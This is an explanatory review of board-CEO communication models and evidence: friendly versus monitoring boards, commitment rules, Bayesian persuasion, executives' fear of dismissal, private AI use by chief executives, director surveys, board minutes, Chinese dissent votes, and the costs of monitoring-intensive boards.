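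Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2019) added equity pay for the chief executive to the published version of their model. Equity could in principle replace board friendliness, but they find that shareholders who want better communication typically use both, as they explain in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024). One likely reason is that shareholders' loss grows with the square of the directors' bias toward the chief executive. A slight bias therefore does little harm, and combining it with some equity can be better for shareholders than relying on equity alone.

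Friendly boards tend to award their chief executives generous equity, but this correlation alone cannot show whether a board serves the executive or the shareholders. Many researchers have taken it as a sign that the chief executive controls the board. In the model, however, shareholders choose a friendly board and generous equity together to obtain honest reports.

In Chen, Guay and Lambert's model, equity pay also motivates managers to share information with directors and ask for their advice. But Levit points to a complication when boards can reverse decisions. An executive with a larger stake cares relatively less about the embarrassment of a reversal, and shareholders who have given away part of the firm gain less from correcting a bad decision. In the quadratic model, reversal starts to damage advice once the executive's share exceeds τ/(τ + δ). This threshold is one half when a reversal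 costs both sides the same, which is far more than hired chief executives usually hold.

### A board that commits to a rule in advance

Some boards set a decision rule before they hear from the chief executive, such as a limit below which the executive can spend freely. In *The value of board commitment*, Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2021) study a board that can make such a rule binding.

In the snack plant example, unbiased directors could announce that the chief executive may invest only $35 million or $75 million. After discouraging research, both amounts are equally far from the $55 million the executive wants, so the executive has no reason to pick the larger one. The company then invests the same amounts as it would with the friendly board. This works only if the directors keep their promise. Once they know that the news is bad, they would rather invest $30 million, and a chief executive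 who expected them to do that would go back to reporting good news every time.

If the board can commit, shareholders never want a friendly one. The two amounts depend on the chief executive's preferences, not the directors', so antagonistic directors would offer the same two. But they dislike these amounts more, so they investigate harder. In the example, the best board would invest $15 million less than shareholders want. It discovers the true demand 29% of the time, compared with 19% for the friendly board, and shareholders are about 1% better off.

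Commitment can also hurt shareholders. When the chief executive's information is poor, shareholders want the board to investigate, but a board that can get an honest report through a binding rule has less reason to. In the example with 55% accurate research, shareholders would prefer a board that could not commit.

Baldenius and colleagues suggest that a staggered board, on which only some directors face election each year, may find it easier to commit because it deals with the chief executive over a longer period. They cite findings that staggered boards monitor less. Other researchers have treated this as a fault, but Baldenius and colleagues reply that such boards may need to monitor less because they communicate better. Staggering also protects managers from takeovers, so evidence about staggered boards cannot isolate the effect of commitment.

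A binding choice between two amounts gives the chief executive part of the decision. The earlier *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) treats the mix of directors and the choice of who decides as one problem. Some directors are monitors and others are advisers, and both the board and the chief executive may have private information. Because they communicate by cheap talk, some of the directors' information is lost if the chief executive decides, and some of the chief executive's is lost if the board decides. A board with many knowledgeable advisers therefore has more reason to keep the decision.

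Baldenius and colleagues conclude that powerful chief executives who choose their own directors may want more monitors than shareholders would. One possible explanation is that directors with little knowledge are more likely to leave decisions to the executive. Rules such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which strengthen a board's monitoring role, would then do harm where the conflict between executives and shareholders is most severe. Qiu, in *Board fiduciary duty, communication, and compensation*, similarly concludes that stricter legal duties to shareholders can weaken directors' effort and reduce the total value of the firm's shares when that conflict is severe.

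### When the executive designs the evidence

In the models so far, the chief executive can only talk. *Board bias, information, and investment efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2025) studies a chief executive who gathers information about a project and then decides whether to ask the board to approve it. If the project is novel, for instance because it uses a new technology or enters a new market, the executive can also choose what kind of information to collect, a type of problem economists call Bayesian persuasion.

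A simplified example shows why a strict board can help. Suppose the food company has ideas for 100 new products. Thirty would succeed and earn $10 million each, and 70 would fail and lose $10 million each, but nobody knows which are which. The chief executive wants the board to approve as many as possible and designs the consumer test that each product must take. The directors see how the test works and what it shows, and the executive cannot falsify the result. Every good product passes. The executive decides how easy the test is, which determines how many bad products also pass.

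Directors who care only about expected profit approve any product with at least a 50% chance of success. The chief executive therefore makes the test easy enough for 30 bad products to pass along with the 30 good ones, and the directors approve all 60. A tougher test would mean fewer approvals, and an easier one would leave each product that passed with less than a 50% chance, so the directors would approve none.

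Directors who are biased against approval demand a higher chance of success, and the chief executive has to make the test harder:

| Chance of success the board requires | Bad products that pass | Products approved | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 | $0 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 | $200 million |
| 90% | about 3 | about 33 | about $267 million |

The neutral directors learn something from their test, but the products that fail cost shareholders everything they earn from the others. Raising the bar to 75% blocks bad proposals that the board would otherwise have accepted, and it also changes which test the chief executive runs, so the directors receive better evidence about every product. Gregor and Michaeli find that, in their fuller model, only a sufficiently conservative board disciplines how the executive gathers information, and a slight lean against approval is not enough.

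A strict board can lose money for shareholders when the chief executive cannot design the evidence. Suppose the company also considers routine proposals, such as replacing an old oven, and that standard engineering data give each a 65% chance of success with the same gains and losses. A neutral board approves them and gains $3 million on average from each, while a board that requires a 75% chance of success rejects them all. Compared with the neutral board, the strict board gains $2 million more per new product idea but $3 million less per routine proposal, so shareholders prefer it only if new product ideas make up more than 60% of proposals.

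In the model, the best board for shareholders is therefore either neutral or biased against approval. It still approves too many novel projects, as the 75% board does in the example, where a quarter of the approved products fail. In Gregor and Michaeli's (2024) working paper version, boards with more expertise are more likely to be conservative, but their bias is weaker. Gregor and Michaeli also find that bias and commitment are substitutes. A neutral board that could bind itself to a 75% bar for new products alone would get the better test without rejecting the ovens. Without a binding rule, neutral directors would want to approve a product with a 60% chance of success, and the chief executive would design the test accordingly.

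In this argument, directors know how the chief executive produced the evidence. If the chief executive could secretly run several tests and show the board only the one the product passed, a higher bar would lead to harder tests but also more hidden ones.

### What makes strictness lower or raise disclosure

The effect of a strict board depends heavily on whether directors can check what the chief executive tells them. A forecast of the savings from buying the snack maker is mostly judgement, so a board that disagrees more with the executive learns less from it. If directors can see the questions and sample behind a customer survey, however, a strict board can refuse to act on a weak one, which gives the executive a reason to commission a better survey.

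The threat of having a decision reversed affects a chief executive in opposite ways, depending on who holds the information. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the executive must speak before the board can advise, so an executive who would suffer badly from losing control says less. In Levit's model, the directors already have the information, and the same executive listens more. Adams and Ferreira's model therefore implies that a chief executive who is close to retirement or has a generous severance package will be more open with the board, while Levit's implies that this executive will pay less attention to it. The introduction to Levit's 2017 draft has the second prediction the other way round, but the formula supports the version given here. Both models reduce the executive's fear to a fixed loss or a simple cost of reversal, and leave out how a board uses what it learns to judge whether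 to dismiss the executive.

A board that can make binding promises can be strict without losing information. Levit notes that if the directors could commit to fully undoing every deviation, a chief executive with any dislike of reversals would aim for the project the directors prefer. The directors would then have no reason to slant their advice, and all of it would reach the executive. But the executive must believe the directors will intervene even when doing so no longer benefits them. Such a promise is more believable for an investment with a clear price, such as a plant, than for a broad question of strategy, where nobody outside the boardroom could tell whether the directors had kept it.

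## Fear of dismissal, and asking an AI instead of the board

A chief executive who brings a hard question to the directors also gives them evidence about his or her ability. In the models so far, the executive risks only losing control of one decision, but the directors may also conclude that someone else should run the company. Economists use the term "career concerns" for an executive's incentive to protect their reputation for ability, and so their job and future pay.

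### Disclosure as a test of ability

Adams and Ferreira first based the friendly board argument on fear of dismissal. In their February 2003 draft, a manager must decide on an unusual project, such as entering a new market, and privately forms a view of whether the firm's circumstances are good or bad. An able manager is always right about this, while a weak one is sometimes wrong but right more than half the time. Nobody, including the manager, knows which kind the firm has.

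The manager can share this view with the directors, who then give better advice. Later the board may monitor and find out what the circumstances really were. The directors can then assess the manager's judgement only if the manager shared the view. If that view was wrong, they know that the manager is weak and hire a replacement.

Suppose that half of all managers are able and that weak ones are right 60% of the time. One manager in five then misjudges the circumstances. A board that monitors, and has no other evidence of ability, dismisses 20% of the managers who disclosed their view and none of those who kept quiet. (The draft's formula for this added risk mistakenly counts the able managers too, but the correction leaves its conclusions intact.)

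The manager owns some of the firm's shares and so gains from better advice, but loses the private benefits of control if dismissed by the board. The manager therefore discloses only if the probability of monitoring is at or below a threshold, which is higher for managers with more shares and lower for those with larger private benefits. Shareholders may choose a board whose probability of monitoring is no higher than this threshold.

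### What a request for help reveals

Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, returned to the fear of dismissal, and let the firm choose the executive's pay and the executive use AI. Their chief executive has knowledge z, and finds a deal of difficulty x. Both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can observe either. The first of two periods runs as follows:

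1. The executive spends effort to find a deal and judges whether it is sound. The judgement is right if x is no greater than z, which happens half the time.
2. The executive checks the work and learns whether it was right.
3. An executive who got it wrong can ask the board for help or say nothing. The directors do not know about the deal unless the executive brings it to them.
4. The board decides whether to keep the executive before anyone sees how the deal turned out.

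An executive who could not judge the first deal alone probably knows less than average. The executive's knowledge, the difficulty of that deal and the difficulty of the next one can fall in six orders, all equally likely. In three of them the first deal is too hard for the executive, and in only one of those three is the next deal easy enough. An executive who failed alone therefore has a 1/3 chance of managing the next deal alone, and expected knowledge of 1/3. By the same count, both figures are 2/3 for an executive who succeeded. For a new hire, they are 1/2.

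Executives who succeeded have no reason to ask for help, so the directors can infer from a request that the executive failed, and they would rather have the new hire. In Ferreira and Li's example, the board's help produces a correct judgement 60% of the time, and no more often because a board that works on a deal neglects its routine duties. In the last period nobody has a job left to protect, so every executive who is stuck asks for help. A new hire then makes a good decision 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the executive who failed before. If a good decision is worth $100 million to the food company, replacing the executive is worth $6.7 million.

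### Why the firm keeps executives it would rather replace

On the same scale, the executive in the example gets private benefits of $4.8 million from keeping the job for the second period, and the effort of finding a deal costs the executive $2 million. The best contract pays a bonus of $4 million if the first deal succeeds. An executive who is stuck and asks the board has a 60% chance of the bonus, worth $2.4 million, while one who says nothing gets no bonus but keeps the job. If asking led to certain dismissal, the executive would lose $4.8 million to gain $2.4 million and would say nothing. At a 50% chance of dismissal, the expected loss equals the expected gain, and the executive asks.

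Shareholders therefore elect a board that will dismiss only half of the executives who ask for help. After an executive asks, shareholders would gain $6.7 million by replacing the executive every time. But executives who expected this would stop asking, so shareholders again commit in advance by electing directors who may be unwilling to dismiss a colleague.

A bonus of $8 million would also keep executives talking to a fully independent board, but it would add $3.2 million to expected pay and bring only $1.7 million of gains from extra dismissals. Severance pay works better, since paying each dismissed executive $2.4 million would have the same effect at an expected cost of $1.2 million. Ferreira and Li recognise this and assume a cap on severance, without which firms would choose full independence whenever a replacement is worth more than the executive's private benefits. They cite American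 tax penalties that in effect limit severance to three times base salary, and advisers on shareholder votes who object to generous exit terms. Firms could still make large payments under such a limit, so the argument for a friendly board is strongest where the job is worth far more to the executive than any severance the firm could pay.

### An AI that the executive can ask in private

Ferreira and Li next give the executive an AI system to consult at almost no cost and without the board's knowledge. It can help in two ways. As a coworker, it solves a share κ (kappa) of the problems the executive couldn't solve. As a tool, it multiplies the executive's own knowledge by α (alpha). A system with a κ of 20% is fairly capable. It would solve about 45% of all problems, but only 20% of those the executive couldn't solve, because these are harder than average.

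The table applies Ferreira and Li's formulas to their example values. Profit covers both periods.

| AI available to the executive | Bonus for a good first deal | Chance that a request for help leads to dismissal | Share of all executives who lose the job | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0m | 50.0% | 25.0% | $156.5m |
| Coworker (κ = 20%) | $3.3m | 27.8% | 13.9% | $156.3m |
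| Tool (α = 1.5) | $3.0m | 37.5% | 12.5% | $170.4m |
| Both | $2.7m | 22.7% | 7.6% | $170.0m |

With the coworker, a stuck executive can get a 20% chance of the bonus without telling anyone, so the board's help is worth less and the executive will accept less risk of dismissal to get it. With the bonus still at $4 million, the tolerable risk falls from 50% to 33%. A friendlier board also makes a failed search less dangerous, so a smaller bonus is enough to motivate the executive to look for deals. The smaller bonus further reduces the value of the board's help, so the risk of dismissal has to fall to 28%.

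Shareholders save about $0.5 million in expected bonuses but lose about $0.7 million because they replace fewer weak executives. The net loss of $0.2 million is tiny beside a profit of $156 million, so in this example the coworker changes who keeps the job much more than it changes the firm's value. The executive is no better off, because lower pay exactly offsets the greater job security.

The executive in this account never uses the AI coworker to rescue a failed deal, because the board gives better advice and shareholders have made it friendly enough that the executive goes there instead. The loss comes from the AI's availability, so a company could suffer it even if a record of its chief executive's AI use contained nothing of interest. All this holds only while the board is the better adviser, which could change as AI improves. In the example, the board's best level of independence falls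 to zero as κ approaches 60%, and beyond that point the executive has no reason to consult the directors about a deal.

The AI affects the choice of board through pay. With α at 1.5, the executive judges two deals in three correctly without the board's help, so effort pays off more often and the firm can offer a smaller bonus. The executive then has less to gain from the board's help, and shareholders must again choose a friendlier board, even though the gain from each replacement doubles to $13.3 million. That gain doubles because the AI improves a new hire's chances but not those of an executive who failed even with its help. The firm is still much better off, since its executives make more good decisions.

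An AI that makes deals easier to find has the same effect on pay and independence as the tool. The effect of an AI that finds deals by itself depends on how good it is. At first the firm has to raise the bonus to keep the executive from leaving the search to the AI, and the larger bonus lets shareholders choose a stricter board. Once the AI is good enough, the firm stops paying for the executive's effort, and both the bonus and the monitoring fall to their minimum.

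### Why directors' own use of AI offsets only part of this

Directors can use AI too, and a board that gives better advice can be stricter because executives gain more by asking. Suppose the executive's AI solves 10% of the problems the executive couldn't solve. The chance of dismissal after a request then falls from 50% to 38%. If AI also raises the board's success rate from 60% to 70%, the chance of dismissal recovers only to 45%. The two improvements offset each other when the executive chooses between asking the board and asking AI, but the executive's bonus is still smaller than before.

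In this example, no improvement in the board's advice would bring dismissals back to their old level. That would take a success rate of 76%, and at that rate replacing a weak executive gains only $4 million. The dismissed executive loses $4.8 million of private benefits, for which the firm has to compensate executives in advance, so shareholders would prefer no dismissals.

Using AI to inspect the company does not help either. In Ferreira and Li's model, the board has some chance of discovering on its own that the executive is stuck on a deal. This changes nothing, because shareholders have already made the board friendly enough for the executive to come forward. The result would differ if directors could punish silence, but Ferreira and Li assume they cannot, as in the original friendly board model.

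Ferreira thinks AI is more likely to favour executives. In an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), he argues that chief executives work with AI daily while most independent directors serve part-time. He gives the example of a chief executive who once relied on the board's experience to think through an acquisition. Now that AI can quickly produce summaries and scenarios, this executive may involve the directors later, so they see less of how the decision developed.

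### Boards that dismiss too readily

The fear of dismissal does not always favour a friendly board. *Aggressive Boards and CEO Turnover* (Aghamolla and Hashimoto, 2021) starts from the same dilemma, that seeking good advice can reveal something bad about the person who seeks it, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a friendlier board can learn less, and shareholders improve communication by committing to an aggressive board that replaces chief executives more often than their ability alone would justify.

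Changing the dismissal rule in Ferreira and Li's example shows how this might work. Silence is attractive there because it protects the job completely. Suppose instead that a fully independent board dismissed every executive who asked for help and half of those who did not. Silence would then save a job worth $4.8 million only half the time, for an expected gain of $2.4 million. The board's help is worth exactly that much, so executives who were stuck would ask for it.

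An aggressive board also dismisses good executives. In the example, dismissing all the failed executives would gain shareholders about $3.3 million on average, but dismissing half of the successful ones would cost them half of that gain. The remaining half equals the friendly board's gain from dismissing half of the failed executives, and the bonus would be the same, so shareholders would do no better with the aggressive board. Shareholders do better with an aggressive board only under other conditions, and Aghamolla and Hashimoto predict more turnover where performance is harder to assess and less where talent varies widely.

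They also predict that boards are more aggressive where their advice matters more. Dismissal figures may not distinguish the two theories here, because Ferreira and Li's board can also dismiss more often where its advice is better. A sharper test would be whether boards keep executives they believe to be weak or dismiss executives they believe to be good, but outsiders rarely know what directors believe.

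Directors also have reputations to protect, which Ferreira and Li leave out. *Information control, career concerns, and corporate governance* (Song and Thakor, 2006) studies a board that screens the chief executive's ideas, while the chief executive controls the precision of the board's information. Career concerns lead directors to distort their recommendations in ways that vary with the business cycle. Career concerns also sometimes lead the chief executive to give the board vaguer information, and in economic upturns the chief executive sometimes prefers less able directors.

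### Evidence on executives and AI advice

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and Bloom, 2026) reports a survey of executives in which more than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Chief executives used it more often than finance chiefs and other senior executives, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, NBER's summary of the survey. These findings don't show what the executives used AI for, which could have been drafting emails, or whether they asked it questions they would otherwise have taken to the board.

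Ferreira and Li also cite experiments on whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it would not be a sensible shortcut.

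In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% when AI was available, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Participants who gained or lost ten cents per answer consulted the AI less often and were right more often, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. The pattern also held when the advice appeared on the screen without being requested.

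These results apply only indirectly to boardrooms. Nobody judged the participants' ability or could dismiss them, the stakes were small, and the advice was wrong by design. The results also suggest a different problem from the one Ferreira and Li describe. Their executive knows for certain when a deal is too hard and decides whether to admit it, whereas people in the experiments seemed to become less aware of what they did not know. An executive unaware of a problem would not raise it with even the friendliest board.

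The model of AI in the boardroom is untested. Adams and Ferreira's 2003 draft included an indirect test of its theory on 358 Fortune 500 companies. They measured monitoring by the share of outside directors and the share of meeting time spent in monitoring committees. As they had predicted, monitoring first fell and then rose as the chief executive's shareholding increased. They warn that causation could run in other directions, and the data did not cover what executives told their boards.

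Ferreira and Li do not test their prediction that chief executives' use of AI leads to less independent boards, lower incentive pay and fewer dismissals. Testing it would be hard because companies usually adopt AI in many departments at once, and higher productivity may change a company's pay and board for unrelated reasons. A researcher would have to find an event that changed the chief executive's own use of AI and little else about the firm. That use is also hard to observe because it is private, and the AI's effect in the model depends on that privacy.

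## What directors report about the information they receive

Most studies, like Adams and Ferreira's 2003 test, have no record of what executives told their boards and usually infer disclosure from company results, such as the returns on acquisitions. A few researchers have gathered more direct evidence by asking directors whether they were told enough or by studying records of what boards asked for and voted against.

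### A survey of Sweden's listed companies

In July 2006 Adams sent a survey to all 1,796 directors and chief executives who lived in Sweden and had served at a company listed there in 2005. The 628 people who replied were 502 directors and 126 chief executives or their deputies, at 250 of the 286 companies. Sweden's statistics office collected the replies and removed the names, so directors could criticise a chief executive safely.

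At most one senior manager can sit on a Swedish board, and the chief executive cannot chair it. Nearly all the directors were therefore outsiders who depended on management for information, although large shareholders and employees often have seats and may have their own sources.

Directors rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). They answered the first two with a recent important strategic decision in mind and the others about their role in general.

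| Statement, shortened | Directors' average |
|---|---|
| Management gave me sufficient information about the decision | 4.80 |
| I voiced my views in the discussion | 4.90 |
| Management values my input on strategy | 4.80 |
| The chief executive often asks me for advice | 3.96 |
| I am friends with the chief executive | 3.46 |
| I spend more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy | 2.50 |

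On average, directors thought management had told them enough. This is consistent with the friendly board argument, in which shareholders often choose a board that the chief executive is willing to inform. The argument also predicts that management tells stricter boards less.

### Who feels well informed

Adams compared directors, adjusting for their age and experience, the size of the board and company, and the industry. Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed. The estimates imply that each extra point on the advice question was associated with about 24% higher odds of a director giving a higher rating to the information they received.

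Monitoring alone did not significantly predict less information. Each extra point on the monitoring question was associated with about 8% lower odds of a higher information rating, but the margin of error runs from 21% lower to 7% higher. The survey is consistent with either a modest loss of information or none.

The link was clearer among directors whose main employer was in the same industry as the company. These directors felt better informed than others overall, but less so the more they saw themselves as monitors. Each extra point on the monitoring question went with about 21% lower odds of a higher rating, while there was almost no link for directors from other industries. A difference this large between the two groups would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. If the difference is real, one explanation is that people who know the industry can tell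 when something is missing. A director who works in the snack business would expect to hear about a target's largest customer, while a retired banker might not think to ask.

The evidence that monitors take less part in board discussions is stronger. Each extra point on the monitoring question was associated with 22% lower odds of a higher rating for voicing views and 20% lower odds of a higher rating for feeling that management valued the director's input. Chief executives who thought their boards mainly evaluated management also said they valued directors' input less. Executives who expect little useful advice have less to gain from sharing information, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. But Adams points out that directors may need some distance from a decision to judge the person who made it, so monitors who say little may still be well informed.

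Directors who called themselves friends of the chief executive were much more likely to say that the executive asked them for advice, which supports the idea that friendship encourages consultation. They were no less likely to describe themselves as monitors. The survey also shows that friendship is hard to detect from outside, because having attended the same university as the chief executive was only weakly related to being a friend.

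### What directors' answers leave open

Directors can report only the gaps they notice. If the food company's chief executive never mentioned that the snack maker might lose its largest customer, the directors could vote for the deal and honestly rate their information at 6. A survey like this one therefore understates any loss of information when chief executives successfully hide things from directors. Adams doubted that chief executives who held back information would admit it, and so did not ask them whether they shared enough.

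Directors and executives also differed on who makes strategic decisions in the same kind of board. Directors agreed strongly that the board usually made the final decision on strategic issues (4.95) and tended to disagree that management did (2.92). Chief executives and their deputies agreed more that management did (3.93) than that the board did (3.55). At least one group overestimates its own role, which is a reason for caution about the other answers.

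The direction of causation is also uncertain. Executives may ask for advice from directors they already trust and keep informed, so the requests may result from openness rather than cause it. Directors who feel poorly informed may respond by evaluating management more closely, so even a strong link between monitoring and poor information would not show that strict monitoring made executives secretive.

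Directors who thought their board had the final say on strategy reported more advising. They also reported less monitoring, though this result was less consistent. Adams takes this as a sign that directors in control monitor less to encourage communication. The pattern could also arise because directors with no say over strategy have little to do except evaluate the people who decide it.

The monitoring question only loosely matches the theory. It measures how directors divide their time, so someone who works hard at both monitoring and advising scores low. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive responds instead to the chance that the whole board will take over a decision. Executives also usually give every director the same papers. If a strict board led them to put less information in those papers, its advisers and monitors would all be less informed, and a comparison between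 individual directors could miss the effect.

The survey is good evidence that advice and information go together, but weak evidence that strict boards are told less. Testing the second claim properly would require measuring how strict each board is as a whole and checking what its chief executive knew.

### What boards ask for in their meetings

Minutes don't depend on directors' memories or their flattering views of themselves. In *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) analysed the Israeli minutes mentioned earlier, which cover one year at each of 11 companies between 2007 and 2009. The government held a large stake in all of them, and their 402 board and committee meetings dealt with 2,459 decisions and updates.

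The average board asked for further information or a later update on 8% of the issues it discussed, with a range of 1% to 21% across companies. Boards asked most often about audits, contracts and personnel, which are mainly supervisory matters. In 99% of decisions, management presented the board with only one option. The minutes do not show how often directors received what they had asked for, because executives often supply it outside the meeting.

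A high rate of requests could mean that management says too little or that the directors are diligent, so the count can mislead. At two of the companies, the chief executive asked the board to approve a costly early retirement plan, and directors asked what it would cost. One chief executive gave a single total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other provided a detailed breakdown, but the directors still wanted to know which employees would qualify and which professions the company would hire from. They approved the plan only after receiving the answers at their next meeting. The board that asked for more had received more information at the outset and ended up better informed. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the friendly board argument, although two cases cannot establish a pattern.

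The same study contains a rare documented case of an executive who stopped reporting bad news. A young chief executive was good at launching projects and raising money but worse at running the company day to day. The operating figures the board regularly received got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that they had the wrong person. Some of them told the chief executive so, and the chief executive found a job elsewhere. The company publicly thanked the executive, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that nobody could have known from public information that the board had forced the change.

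This executive had the motive that Ferreira and Li describe, since the missing figures were evidence of weak ability. Withholding them did not save the executive's job, perhaps because directors who are used to seeing a figure can notice when it is missing. In the original friendly board model, by contrast, directors do not know what to ask for. The case also does not show that strictness caused the silence, because an executive with poor results would have a reason to hide them from almost any board.

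These boards may also be unusually passive. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on the company's performance. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active.

### What independent directors vote against

China requires listed companies to disclose directors' dissenting votes, which gives researchers a much larger record. *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas* (Malenko, Masulis and Wang, 2026) covers 1.2 million board proposals from 3,658 companies between 2005 and 2018. Independent directors dissented in 0.079% of their votes, or about one in 1,260. The rate was 0.112% on major related-party transactions, which are deals with the controlling shareholder or its affiliates that can drain money from the company.

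At least one director objected to about 1% of these related-party proposals, about 1% of other investments, acquisitions and restructurings, and 0.3% of proposals on pay, bylaws and other internal governance. Objections are thus rare in all these categories, but more common where a bad decision can cost the company a lot of money.

Dissent depends on more than what directors know. Directors appointed by minority shareholders dissented four times as often as independent directors. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, found that directors who were more concerned about their careers were more likely to dissent, and that dissenters later gained more board seats. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* found that independent directors were also more likely to object in the 60 days before the chair who had appointed them left, and after the departure.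 They had less reason to be loyal by then, though they were presumably no better informed.

A director has to understand a proposal to find fault with it. Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024) argue in *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards* that effective monitoring depends partly on directors' ability to overcome an information barrier. A low rate of dissent could therefore mean either that directors are content or that management keeps them uninformed.

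A board may also settle its disagreements before it meets. Malenko and colleagues interviewed a corporate lawyer and seven directors who between them had served at 19 Chinese companies. All said that directors are active before the meeting. An American director in an earlier set of interviews said, "You are basically trying to wire things before you show up to the meeting." Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, by contrast, believe that most of a board's work happens during meetings. If the directors in these interviews are right, minutes and votes both leave out much of the conversation in which an executive would confide in the board or hold back.

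The Chinese data show that the threat of an objection changes what management brings to the board. After 2014, new disclosure practices made small shareholders' opposition more visible at companies listed in Shenzhen than at those in Shanghai. This strengthened directors whose backers held just under 5% of the shares, since an angry backer could now embarrass management at a shareholder meeting. Related-party deals then made up a smaller share of the proposals on the agendas of boards with such directors. The estimated fall is about 1.8 percentage points for one such director on a nine-member board, compared with an average share of 6.7%. The change did not help directors whose backers held just over 5%, and they had no clear effect.

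Stricter boards in this setting saw fewer related-party proposals, so by a simple count they received less information. Shareholders probably gained, because most of the missing proposals were ones they had reason to fear. Companies were also more likely to drop or revise a related-party proposal after a director on a stricter board had objected to it, which suggests that management was abandoning deals and not merely hiding them. The records would not show deals that executives carried out without telling the board.

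## What intense monitoring costs in acquisitions, innovation and advice

Surveys and minutes give some idea of what directors hear, but don't show whether shareholders lose money when directors hear less. Researchers study that by comparing the results of companies whose boards monitor more with those whose boards monitor less. In the best-known comparison, *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) found that boards which concentrated on monitoring did it better but gave worse advice, and that on balance their companies were worth less.

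### Counting committee seats

Faleye and colleagues call a board monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sit on at least two of the three principal monitoring committees. The board in the earlier example, with five independent directors and nine committee seats, meets this definition.

The study covers companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 1998 to 2006. It leaves out financial firms and utilities, where regulation can limit the board's role. The most detailed figures are in the January 2009 draft, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg*, which has 10,636 yearly observations of 2,051 companies. In that draft, 56.9% of boards were monitoring-intensive.

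Such boards became more common around the time of the reforms. *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, puts the share at 48% in 2000, 65% in 2004 and 61% in 2011. It also reports that at 40 large companies, the three committees together met 12 times in 2000 and 19 times in 2011.

Counting seats measures directors' workload, whereas Adams and Ferreira's model is about their readiness to overrule the chief executive. Small boards qualify as monitoring-intensive more easily because they have fewer people to share the seats. Among boards below the median size, 65.5% qualified, compared with 41.9% of the rest.

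### What the extra monitoring achieved

The draft reports three gains, the first of which concerns chief executive turnover. A new chief executive arrived in 12.2% of the yearly observations, and the rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher under monitoring-intensive boards. When a company's share return fell one standard deviation below average, the chance of a change of chief executive rose by 3.3 percentage points under these boards and by 1.2 points under others. The figures count every such change, including retirements.

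Total pay was also about 4.6% lower under monitoring-intensive boards. Faleye and colleagues estimated normal pay from a company's size, performance, risk and growth prospects, and counted anything above it as overpayment. Under these boards, the chance of overpayment fell by 3.5 percentage points from about 51%. Salaries and cash bonuses did not differ, and pay did not follow shareholder returns more closely. In their draft, Faleye and colleagues attribute the difference to share and option awards, but one of the two results for those awards in their table has the opposite sign, so that detail is doubtful.

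The last gain was in financial reporting. Reported profit depends partly on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and managers can use those estimates to flatter or smooth the figures. Faleye and colleagues calculated the expected accounting adjustments for each company and measured how far the actual adjustments differed from them. The differences were significantly smaller at companies with monitoring-intensive boards.

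This last finding complicates the claim that strict boards learn less, because better accounts inform directors as well as investors. Strict boards may receive more reliable figures but hear fewer of the chief executive's doubts about strategy.

### What the companies lost

The draft examined 776 acquisitions, each worth at least $150 million, by 397 companies. It measured how much the buyer's share price moved over the three days around each announcement, after adjusting for the general market. On this measure, share prices fell by 0.75% on average. The result was about 1.5 percentage points worse for buyers with monitoring-intensive boards, which would be a loss of $150 million for a company worth $10 billion. Investors were also 9.8 percentage points less likely to welcome these buyers' deals, against an average of 47.7%.

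Announcement returns measure investors' initial reaction to an acquisition, not how it turned out. Even so, if a board had blocked only bad deals, the average announcement return on the deals it approved should have been higher.

The published study added tests of innovation. Companies with monitoring-intensive boards spent less on research and development, received fewer patents, and had their patents cited less often, according to the summary of the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review.

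Faleye and colleagues compared the gains with the losses using Tobin's q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in the accounts. The ratio averaged 2.10 and was 0.113 lower under a monitoring-intensive board, a loss of about 5.4%, which they put at $540 million for the average company. Very large companies raise that average, and the median company's shares were worth only $1.4 billion in total. Still, the savings on pay are far smaller, since 4.6% of a $10 million package is $460,000.

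The loss varied a good deal. The draft ranked companies by complexity, using the number of business lines and regions, research spending, and the share of assets that are not plant and equipment. Its estimates were:

| Company with a monitoring-intensive board | Difference in Tobin's q | As a share of the average q |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | −0.113 | −5.4% |
| Simple operations (lower quartile of complexity) | −0.020 | −1.0% |
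| Complex operations (upper quartile) | −0.122 | −5.8% |
| Seven directors | −0.181 | −8.6% |
| Ten directors | −0.077 | −3.7% |

In the published version, the losses were also largest where acquisitions or innovation contributed most to a company's value. Companies with simple operations therefore lost little when their directors concentrated on monitoring.

Having at least one independent director who sat on none of the three monitoring committees was associated with a q about 0.086 higher, nearly enough to offset the 0.097 reduction that the same calculation gives for a monitoring-intensive board. The benefit appeared only when that director had served for more than a year, so it does not come from newcomers waiting for a committee seat.

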